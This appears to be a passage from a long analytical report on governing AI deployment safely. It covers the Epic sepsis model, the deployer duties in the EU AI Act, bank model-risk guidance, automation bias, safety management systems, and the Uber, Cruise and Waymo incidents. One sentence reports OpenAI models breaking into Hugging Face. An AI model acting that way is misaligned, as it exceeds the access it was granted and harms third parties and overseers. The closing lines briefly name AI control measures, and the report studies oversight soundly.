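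In a letter to the board's safety committee, the three fired researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also expects people to speak less freely, whichever side is right. Employees may hesitate to report a problem if they think OpenAI might have punished someone for a warning, even if they aren't sure it did. Unclear rules about what they may tell an outside auditor make that punishment seem more plausible.

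OpenAI could reduce that fear without publishing secrets. It could give the three written reasons and let the safety committee examine the evidence without the managers who dismissed them. It could also write down what staff may share with each outside auditor before the next investigation begins.

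## Firms that deploy AI built by others

Most firms that use AI bought it from another company, so their staff can't ask the people who trained a model about their concerns, as an engineer at an AI company can. A hospital that buys a tool to predict which patients will fall ill knows its patients and how its wards work, but it usually can't inspect the model. The vendor knows how it built the model but doesn't see how nurses respond to its alerts. Judging whether the tool is safe requires both kinds of knowledge, and each party can assume that the other is checking.

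Even an honest vendor can't tell a buyer exactly how well a tool will work in the buyer's own organisation. Suppose a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, catches 60% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, the tool produces 42 correct alerts and 93 false ones per 1,000 patients, so about 31% of alerts are correct. In a hospital where only 2% develop it, the same tool produces 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so about 11% are correct and nurses have much more reason to ignore them.

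### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that scored each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

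*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital system and reported an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts on 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Of the 843 it did identify, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts added little to what doctors were already doing.

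In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, because hospitals buy such a tool to detect sepsis earlier.

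The Michigan result is consistent with *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), which combined three outside studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The new version did better than the first at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

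### One tool from purchase to withdrawal

A hospital that wants to buy a sepsis tool of this kind could make its chief medical officer accountable for the tool throughout, with a separate owner for each step. The division below is one workable arrangement, not an established standard.

| Step | Owner in the hospital | What the vendor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing | Head of clinical analytics, who had no part in choosing the tool | The definitions behind its accuracy figures, and a trial before purchase |
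| Approval | Chief medical officer | The tool's known limits |
| Monitoring | Physician in charge of sepsis care | Records of scores and alerts, and news of faults found elsewhere |
| Updates | Head of clinical IT | Notice of each change, and a way to postpone it |
| Switching off | Duty physician for a short stop, chief medical officer for withdrawal | A switch that hospital staff can operate |

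The analytics team can run the tool silently for a few months, scoring real patients without showing anyone the alerts. Before the trial, the team's head should settle the definition of sepsis and decide not to count alerts that arrive after treatment has begun as successes. The team can also use the trial to set the alert threshold. To catch 60% of cases with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Michigan needed to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases.

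A committee can advise on approval, but the chief medical officer should sign it. She should also write down the conditions for keeping the tool, such as a minimum share of correct alerts and a maximum number of alerts per nurse per shift. These conditions are much easier to agree on before the hospital has paid for the tool and trained its staff.

Monitoring a tool is hard because using it changes the data. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, both of which count towards the standard definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a model appear more accurate than it is. The physician in charge should therefore also track how soon patients receive treatment and how many die.

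The second version of Epic's sepsis model is a different type of model from the first, so a threshold that suited the old scores may not suit the new ones. The head of IT should hold back an update until the analytics team has repeated its test. But somebody also has to notice when the hospital is running an old version for no good reason. More than 100 health care organisations still used the first version in August 2025, about three years after the second came out.

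Staff come to rely on a tool, which makes it hard to switch off. At the four health systems, the researchers would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but couldn't because clinicians depended on the alerts. A hospital that wants to be able to stop using a tool has to keep a manual way of screening patients and practise using it.

A small rural hospital may have nobody who can do this testing. Hospitals can share the work without sharing patient records. The four health systems did this by each running the same analysis on their own patients and pooling only the results. The vendor could also build the test into its software, but the hospital would still need someone to judge the results.

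### What hospitals do in practice

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of these, 61% had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that testing was more common at hospitals that built their own tools than at those that used their record vendor's. Hospitals that build a model have the staff to test it, but those that buy one need testing more because they know less about the model.

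*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of hospitals using such models in 2024 tested them for accuracy and 74% for bias, but these figures include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The share that tested all or most of them rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias. The *Health Affairs* figures are close to these 2023 shares, so they probably also exclude hospitals that tested only a few models. Testing did increase, but by less than a comparison of the *Health Affairs* figures with the 82% and 74% suggests.

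After launch, 58% of hospitals monitored all or most of their models. In 15% of hospitals, the survey respondent, typically the chief information officer, didn't know whether anyone had tested for accuracy, and in 21% they didn't know whether anyone had tested for bias. Only about half of the hospitals approached took part, and those with weak oversight may have been less willing to answer.

The survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating the models. For predictive AI, 66% of hospitals named a committee or task force, 60% named department leaders, and 55% named a designated senior executive; 74% named more than one of these. Chang and colleagues see a parallel with the three lines model in banking. The survey gives this comparison limited support, because the three lines have different jobs and the survey doesn't show what each group in a hospital did, including whether a committee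 had rejected any tools or had ever met.

Hospitals have since bought much more AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. About 77% used generative AI, which produces text or other content, and 85% of those had a tool from an outside developer other than their record vendor. The most common use was drafting notes from recordings of doctors' conversations with patients. The paper has no figures on testing, and a written note is harder to check against a later diagnosis than a sepsis score is.

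### What other companies report

Surveys of other industries have mostly asked who is in charge of AI. McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed 1,491 people in mid-2024 and published the results in March 2025. Among those whose organisations used AI, 28% said the chief executive oversaw its governance and 17% said the board did. On average, two leaders shared the job. Only 27% of those whose organisations used generative AI said staff reviewed all its output before use. Practice may have changed a good deal since the survey.

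The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed almost 120 British financial firms in 2024. Of these, 84% had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built the models. This limited understanding makes it harder for senior managers to show that they took reasonable steps.

### The duties of deployers under the EU AI Act

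The AI Act gives deployers their own duties when a system is high-risk, a category that includes tools for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Article 26 requires them to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- give human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose
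- monitor the system, and if using it as instructed may create a serious risk, suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities
- report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months

Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. A deployer that changes a system substantially, or sells it under its own name, takes on the provider's much heavier duties.

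These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. A sepsis tool that counts as a medical device would probably have the later date. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a vendor's update could bring an older tool under the rules.

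Article 26 addresses several weaknesses in the usual relationship between vendor and buyer by requiring deployers to report faults to the provider, which can repair them, and to give overseers authority as well as training. But it relies heavily on the provider's instructions and does not explicitly require deployers to test a system's accuracy on local data before using it. A hospital could have run Epic's first sepsis model exactly as instructed and still missed two-thirds of its sepsis cases.

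### US bank guidance on models

American banks have managed the risks of statistical models for much longer, partly because a faulty credit model can cost a bank a lot of money. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a common practice of keeping an inventory of all models in use or under development, detailed enough to judge the risk of each model and of all of them together.

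A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, by checking whether its design and assumptions make sense and comparing its predictions with outcomes. If an urgent need forces the bank to use the model earlier, it should tell the people affected about the model's limits and either restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The bank continues to monitor the model after validation because customers and markets change.

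The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who can get a model changed. These experts need to understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank for others to act on their advice. The risk officer in the earlier example was independent enough to object but lacked the standing. According to the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the bank's organisation chart. This is true but incomplete, because even a rigorous reviewer needs protection from the people whose model she criticises.

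The same principles apply to vendor models, even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret. The bank should learn how the model works and what data its developers used, validate it or have someone else do so, and compare its results with real outcomes. The bank should also document and justify any changes it makes to fit the model to its business.

Regulators can't criticise a bank merely for not following this guidance, although they can act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore wouldn't cover the bank's chatbot. Article 26 probably wouldn't either, because the chatbot answers questions about loans but doesn't decide who gets one.

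In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help examiners assess generative AI and agents. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the framework covers how much a bank can see of the agents its vendors operate, whether vendors report incidents and changes, and who is responsible under the contract when a model harms a customer. The framework creates no new requirements. It sensibly emphasises consequences. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) cites the OCC's example of a simple agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

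State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, got their own list of questions about AI in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* explains that an examiner may ask for a list of software and vendors even from a bank that says it uses no AI, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update. The bank needs this inventory first because it can't validate a model it doesn't know it has.

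### The moral crumple zone

Vendors and buyers can also leave the blame with the person using the tool. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure she could barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

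One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, and the tank they had to infer it from stayed full. So they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had known for weeks about the pipe trouble that started the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

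Elish complains that early accounts concentrated on the last people to act and neglected those who had designed the control room or cut corners on maintenance. She doesn't argue that the operators did nothing wrong. She chose well-known accidents that illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often operators take undue blame. Official inquiries sometimes correct the early accounts, but usually after most people have stopped paying attention.

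A nurse using a sepsis tool could easily end up in this position. In the test of the second version of Epic's tool, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours, unless the hospital silenced repeats. If she dismisses 34 false alerts and then a real one, the record will show that the system warned her and she ignored it, but probably not who chose the alert threshold.

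### What a human reviewer needs

Experiments show that people often miss a machine's mistakes. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with a usually reliable computer aid and some without. Both groups could see the same accurate instruments. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without it.

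Professionals make similar mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced dropped from 82% to about 45%. The radiologists may have been less careful than at work because no patients were at risk, but they also had no queue of patients to hurry them.

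Reviewers need information that helps them recognise an AI system's mistakes, and the system's explanations may not provide it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI, and advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Also showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model raised accuracy by only about two points, which could have been chance. It might help more to tell a nurse how often similar alerts have been right on her ward, or that the tool is unreliable before a patient's first blood test.

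The reviewer also needs time to check each alert. If a check takes five minutes and one alert in 35 is a real case, finding each real case takes nearly three hours. Nobody can do this properly while caring for eight patients, so the hospital has to provide more staff, raise the alert threshold and accept more missed cases, or stop counting her review as a safeguard.

Authority and freedom from punishment are harder to test in a laboratory, and there is less evidence on them. Suppose a loan officer can overrule a credit model only by writing a page of reasons, and her manager blames her if the borrower later defaults. If she accepts the model's refusal, she writes nothing and nobody blames her. She will rarely overrule the model, even if the bank's policy allows it. The bank could also ask for a short reason in a sample of cases where she agrees with the model, and judge her by what she knew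 at the time.

Firms still have reason to hold reviewers accountable, because doing so seems to help when reviewers are able to find the error. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students who had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, or for their overall performance, made fewer mistakes of this kind. But the students had reliable instruments to check against, which the operators at Three Mile Island lacked.

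Reviewers can also overrule a system too often, and a nurse who dismisses correct alerts endangers patients. A firm should compare the results of overruling the system with the results of following it, instead of setting a target number of overrides. Planted errors can test reviewers as well as testers, provided they put no patient at risk. If a nurse misses a real case, the investigator should find out how many alerts she had that shift and who set the alert threshold before deciding whether she was careless.

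## Safety management systems: running the parts together

A nurse may ignore a correct alert because the hospital set the threshold too low, trained her badly, never read the reports of false alarms and gave her too many patients. A different manager is responsible for each of these problems, and they may all miss how the problems combine. Airlines had the same difficulty, so their regulators required them to run a safety management system. Most of its parts are familiar, including an accountable executive, a reporting channel and audits. The system connects them in a loop, so the firm has to find a hazard, reduce it, check that the reduction worked, and start again if it didn't.

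### One hazard from report to repair

The FAA's *Safety Management System* lists four components: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. Suppose a company tests self-driving cars on city streets with an employee in the driver's seat. One evening, a car fails to slow for a man crossing away from any crosswalk. The employee brakes in time and reports the incident that night.

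The company's safety policy, a written commitment that sets safety objectives and assigns accountability, affects whether she bothers to report it. Here the policy also protects staff who report honest mistakes and defines which risks the company will not accept.

The US aviation rule (in the eCFR, the online federal code) defines the next part, risk management, as describing the system, identifying the hazards, and analysing, assessing and controlling the risk. An analyst searches the past month's recordings and finds 200 people who crossed away from a crosswalk. The software failed to predict the path of 30 of them, and an employee took over each time. The accountable executive decides that this is too dangerous, because one distracted employee could lead to a death. New software will take three months, so until then the company lowers its cars' top speed from 45 to 25 mph and puts a second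 person in every car. The engineers also consider what the new software might make worse. A car that brakes for people who might step out will sometimes brake when nobody does, and the driver behind may run into it.

Assurance begins once the changes are in place. People who didn't write the new software repeat the search and find that it fails for 4 people in 200. They count rear-end collisions. They also check the video and find that one of the two seats was empty on a fifth of night shifts. The temporary protection was therefore weaker than the executive believed, and the problem goes back to risk management.

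Promotion covers training and communication. The company shows the recording to other drivers, adds similar crossings to its training, and tells the employee what happened to her report. People are more likely to report problems if earlier reports led to changes.

Assurance is probably the easiest component to skip, because the problem already looks solved by that stage. That may be why OpenAI restarted its hacking tests too soon in July 2026.

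### How launch pressure defeats several checks at once

Suppose a firm has three checks before a launch, and each misses 10% of serious faults. If the checks are independent, only 0.1% of faults get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that in 5% of cases, deadline pressure makes the testers stop early, the risk reviewer drop her questions and the launch committee approve the papers without reading them. Every fault gets through in those cases, so the total share is 5% plus 0.1% of the remaining 95%, or about 5.1%, roughly 50 times what the firm expected.

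A fourth check of the same kind would lower the total only to about 5.01%, because the deadline would disable it too. Halving the number of rushed launches would lower it to 2.6%. The firm could do better with a fourth check that the deadline can't affect, run by people whose pay, promotion and next contract don't depend on the launch. If that check also missed 10% of faults, in rushed and unrushed launches alike, the total would fall to about 0.5%. The usual advice to remove the pressure rather than add checks is therefore right only when the new check would be under the same pressure. Boeing's in-house certifiers of the 737 MAX worked under such pressure.

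These percentages are invented, and a real firm would have trouble measuring its own. If it tested its checks in an ordinary month, it would find that each missed 10% of faults, and it might tell its board that one fault in a thousand gets through. It would have to plant faults in its most hurried launches to learn how many get through under those conditions.

### Evidence that the systems reduce accidents

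Researchers have studied safety management systems mostly in factories and on building sites, where injuries are common enough to count. Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, found 23 relevant articles, of which 13 were good enough to use and only one was of high quality. The results were mostly positive and none was negative, but Robson and colleagues considered the evidence too weak to recommend for or against the systems.

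Five years later, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published a second review, focused on what might apply to transport. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012) started with 2,009 articles and kept 37. Of these, 14 concerned systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes and 23 concerned ordinary injuries at work. Only one study was a randomised trial, and it did not measure whether safety itself improved.

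About half of the 37 studies measured only what people said about safety. This is a serious weakness, because a manager who is proud of the company's safety system will probably also report that the company is safe. Among the 19 studies with objective measures, several found fewer accidents at firms with certified systems. Only four of the 19 dealt with rare catastrophes. In one, scores from a standard safety audit at hazardous European plants did not predict leaks or injuries. Another, from the United States, found no real relationship between a site's everyday injuries and its major accidents, which is consistent with BP's experience at Texas City.

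The studies also differed on which components mattered. Construction research in Thailand pointed to accident investigation, audits, incentives and the management of subcontractors, while American manufacturing research pointed to hazard identification, tracking of repairs and health promotion. Thomas suggests that the effort a firm puts into the whole system may matter more than any one part. That is plausible, but studies too poor to tell the parts apart would lead to the same conclusion. The review's summary states that the systems appear to reduce accidents, but its discussion of rare disasters is less confident.

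Newer studies are better because they follow firms over time and compare them with similar firms. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, matched American workplaces certified to an international safety standard with uncertified ones. They estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. They also found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the benefit.

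Canadian provinces certify firms under a similar programme. Macpherson and colleagues compared 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 others between 2009 and 2020. The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell by 28% more at the certified firms. The benefit was concentrated in larger construction companies, with no effect in small firms or outside construction. In British Columbia and Alberta the extra reduction was 12% to 14%, according to IWH's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates*. Among more than 5,000 Spanish firms, however, certification was only loosely related to accident rates.

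These systems probably prevent some ordinary injuries in firms large enough to run them properly, although matching can't remove every difference between firms. There is less evidence from hospitals. The Netherlands based a national patient safety programme on the airlines' approach. Some aspects of safety improved, but hospitals differed widely in how they carried out the programme and in their results.

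The evidence on risk management is somewhat better. In 1988 the US nuclear regulator required every reactor operator to do a probabilistic risk assessment, a formal estimate of how combinations of faults could lead to a serious accident and how likely each combination is. *Managing Safety‐Related Disruptions*, which used more than 25,000 monthly reports from 101 reactors, found that the monthly number of safety-related disruptions was 8% to 27% lower after operators submitted their assessments. Recurring events fell by 42%, perhaps because the assessments helped operators learn from earlier events. Because the assessments were mandatory, the result doesn't depend on careful operators volunteering. But no operator went without an assessment, and reactors were becoming safer in those years anyway, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers allowed for that trend.

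Critics also worry that a safety management system can grow so large that it defeats its purpose. Australia's rail rules listed 29 components. Thomas points out that firms have limited time and money for safety, so each new component may take effort away from a more important one, and few managers would dare to remove any. An AI company that copied an airline's entire manual could easily spend its first year writing documents.

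### Nuclear plants after their sale

If commercial pressure can disable several checks at once, safety should suffer when a plant's owner starts to depend more on profit. American utilities had operated under regulated prices that covered their costs. From the late 1990s, they sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

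Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. Safety did not deteriorate at the sold reactors and seems to have improved. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced considerably more electricity, which might have been expected to lead to more safety incidents.

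The likely reason is that a nuclear plant is cheap to run once it is built, so every day of closure is expensive. If an outage costs the owner $1 million a day, a $5 million repair that prevents an expected ten days of outage saves twice what it costs. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to prevent outages or to shorten them.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found much smaller and less certain effects on unplanned shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant. Hausman published a reply, so the size of any improvement is disputed, but neither analysis found that the sales made the reactors more dangerous by this measure.

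This seems to conflict with Caskey and Ozel's finding that injuries were more common at companies under pressure to meet profit forecasts. The results may differ because a worker's injury costs a company fairly little, whereas a safety problem at a reactor can stop the whole business. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman stresses that this depends on a strong regulator with the power to shut unsafe plants. The owner of a plant nearing permanent closure might also skip repairs, because there would be little future profit to protect. And researchers can't measure meltdown risk directly, so they have to assume that it rises and falls with the smaller events.

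Robotaxi companies are in a somewhat similar position to the reactors' owners when a state can suspend their permits, but most AI developers are not. OpenAI could keep selling ChatGPT after its models broke into Hugging Face. An executive who expects sales to continue after an accident has less to gain from preventing one.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the company as well as the car. Its 2019 report is one of the most detailed public accounts of how an organisation deployed an AI system that killed someone.

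The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

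The software detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, so that a false alarm would not cause a violent stop. If the car could no longer avoid the crash after that second, it would sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. Uber was relying on the employee at the wheel to take over. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman.

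The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash. It also found that the woman's decision to cross in front of the car may have been due to drugs. But people often cross roads away from crosswalks, and Uber's drivers routinely encountered them and were trained to deal with them. Uber was therefore running software that did not account for a hazard that another part of the company knew about.

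By then Uber had removed or limited several other protections, for different reasons. It had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. It had limited the software's braking because of false alarms. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second employee from each car, which let it put more cars on the road. Each decision may have looked tolerable to the people who made it, but together they left one person to prevent a crash, and people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. A firm can therefore lose several checks for unrelated reasons if nobody keeps track of how many remain.

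Uber had no formal safety plan, no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, was responsible for safety as well as running the tests. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. A company with working safety assurance might have asked how many more violations regular checks would find.

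The NTSB identified weaknesses at Uber in all four components of a safety management system. Uber had changed each component by December 2018, when it resumed testing on public roads.

| Component | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | No safety plan, and a head of operations who also acted as safety manager | A separate safety department under an experienced safety manager |
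| Risk management | Software that ignored mid-block crossings, Volvo's emergency braking off, one employee per car | Software that expects such crossings, Volvo's braking on, two employees per car |
| Assurance | Cameras that supervisors rarely checked | Cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away and send a report to the supervisor |
| Promotion | Phone rules inside a general booklet | Separate rules that each driver signs, with regular retraining |

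Uber also let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern. At first it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Most of the technical changes took only months, but Uber expected the complete safety management system to take four or five years. It sold the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, in January 2021, so nobody can say whether the finished system would have made Uber's cars safer.

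The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the immediate cause, with Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, quoted in the trade magazine ISHN, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the organisation. Arizona prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

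### Cruise and its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. According to Cruise, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled forward to get out of the way and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a safety measure, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise had not made sure the car could detect when pulling over would cause harm.

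Cruise's conduct over the following days did the company even more damage. In meetings with regulators, staff played, or tried to play, a video of the accident and relied on it to reveal the dragging. Connection problems interrupted some showings, and nobody pointed out the dragging, though more than 100 employees already knew of it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

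Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). They blamed poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" attitude to officials. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes their finding that the evidence did not establish that anyone intended to mislead regulators.

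That finding needs some caution because Cruise paid for the review, as *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) notes. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Still, the lawyers' review was far more critical than a public relations exercise would have been, and it gave outsiders details they would not otherwise have had.

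Unlike Uber's testing division before its crash, Cruise had plenty of people who could recognise the problem, and they knew about it within hours. But the information did not reach the officials who could act on it. An internal reporting channel can't fix this if leaders see the regulator as an opponent. A company can at least name one person who must confirm that the report to the authorities includes every known fact about an injury, and have somebody outside the legal and press teams check it.

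Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, the company dismissed nine other executives in December, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Few AI companies have faced consequences this severe for a single injury, and Cruise faced them mainly because California could take its cars off the road.

### Waymo's record and recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. In a 2020 description of its safety methods, it said its teams compare results from simulations, closed tracks and public roads with targets before the cars drive without a person at the wheel. Senior executives on a safety board review the evidence, and the company collects safety concerns from its operations after launch. These practices would give Waymo most of the loop, but the description is its own, and the executives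 who make the final decision also want the service to grow.

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company reported roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo chose the comparison, but it publishes much of the data, and companies must report such crashes to the federal government. The figures can't show how much Waymo's management contributed, because better sensors, slower streets and good engineering could produce the same result.

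They are also weak evidence about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each person killed on the road. At that rate, a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would average about 1.6 deaths over 127 million miles and have a 20% chance of none. The chance would be higher on slower city streets. Even the most experienced robotaxi company needs several hundred million miles to be confident about its fatality rate, and by then it will have replaced much of its software.

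Waymo's recalls are a better guide to how its loop works. These recalls are usually software updates rather than garage repairs. In May 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It had already updated the software the previous November, so the recall was mostly a record of a completed repair.

In the second, less reassuring case, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported in the autumn of 2025 that Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo updated its software in November and issued a recall for about 3,000 cars in December. The update did not fully work. The district went on reporting violations, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation. Much of the evidence came from the district's own cameras on its buses. Other deployers could get similar outside evidence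 by giving customers or local authorities an easy way to report whether a fault has returned.

### Applying the loop to AI models

A robotaxi company knows most of what it is trying to prevent, namely collisions with people, vehicles and objects. The developer of a general-purpose model has to consider bad medical advice, cyberattacks, help with weapons and uses nobody has thought of yet. Its models also change much more often than an aircraft does, sometimes every few weeks.

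Fast change matters less for common faults. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a week and gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000, or about ten a week. If an update doubles the rate, a team that reviews conversations well would probably notice within a week or two. A much worse failure that happens once in 100 million conversations would occur about once every two years, by which time the company would have replaced the model many times. The loop can correct the first fault from experience but not the second, so for rare disasters the company has to rely on testing, limits on what the model can reach, and near misses.

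American rules partly address rapid change by requiring airlines to repeat risk management when they revise a system, rather than wait for their next annual review. An AI company could do the same in proportion to the change. An update to a chatbot's tone might need a short check, while giving it access to customers' bank accounts would need a full assessment. The GPT-4o update shows the risk of letting the product team decide which changes need only a short check, because the fault in that update was a change of tone.

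Engineers and regulators built methods for finding hazards into safety management systems because they had no complete list of hazards when they started. The objection that AI's hazards are too poorly understood for such a system overlooks this history. Thomas describes the history as a haphazard accumulation of good practice. In the 1970s a British committee under Lord Robens recommended that firms manage their own risks instead of only following government rules. More requirements followed disasters such as the release of toxic dioxins at Seveso in Italy in 1976 and the Piper Alpha fire.

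A firm can also protect people from hazards it hasn't identified. A second employee, or Volvo's emergency braking, might have prevented the death without Uber having to predict that its software would mistake a woman for a bicycle. AI companies have similar general protections, such as keeping a model off the internet during tests, monitoring what it does and being able to stop it quickly.

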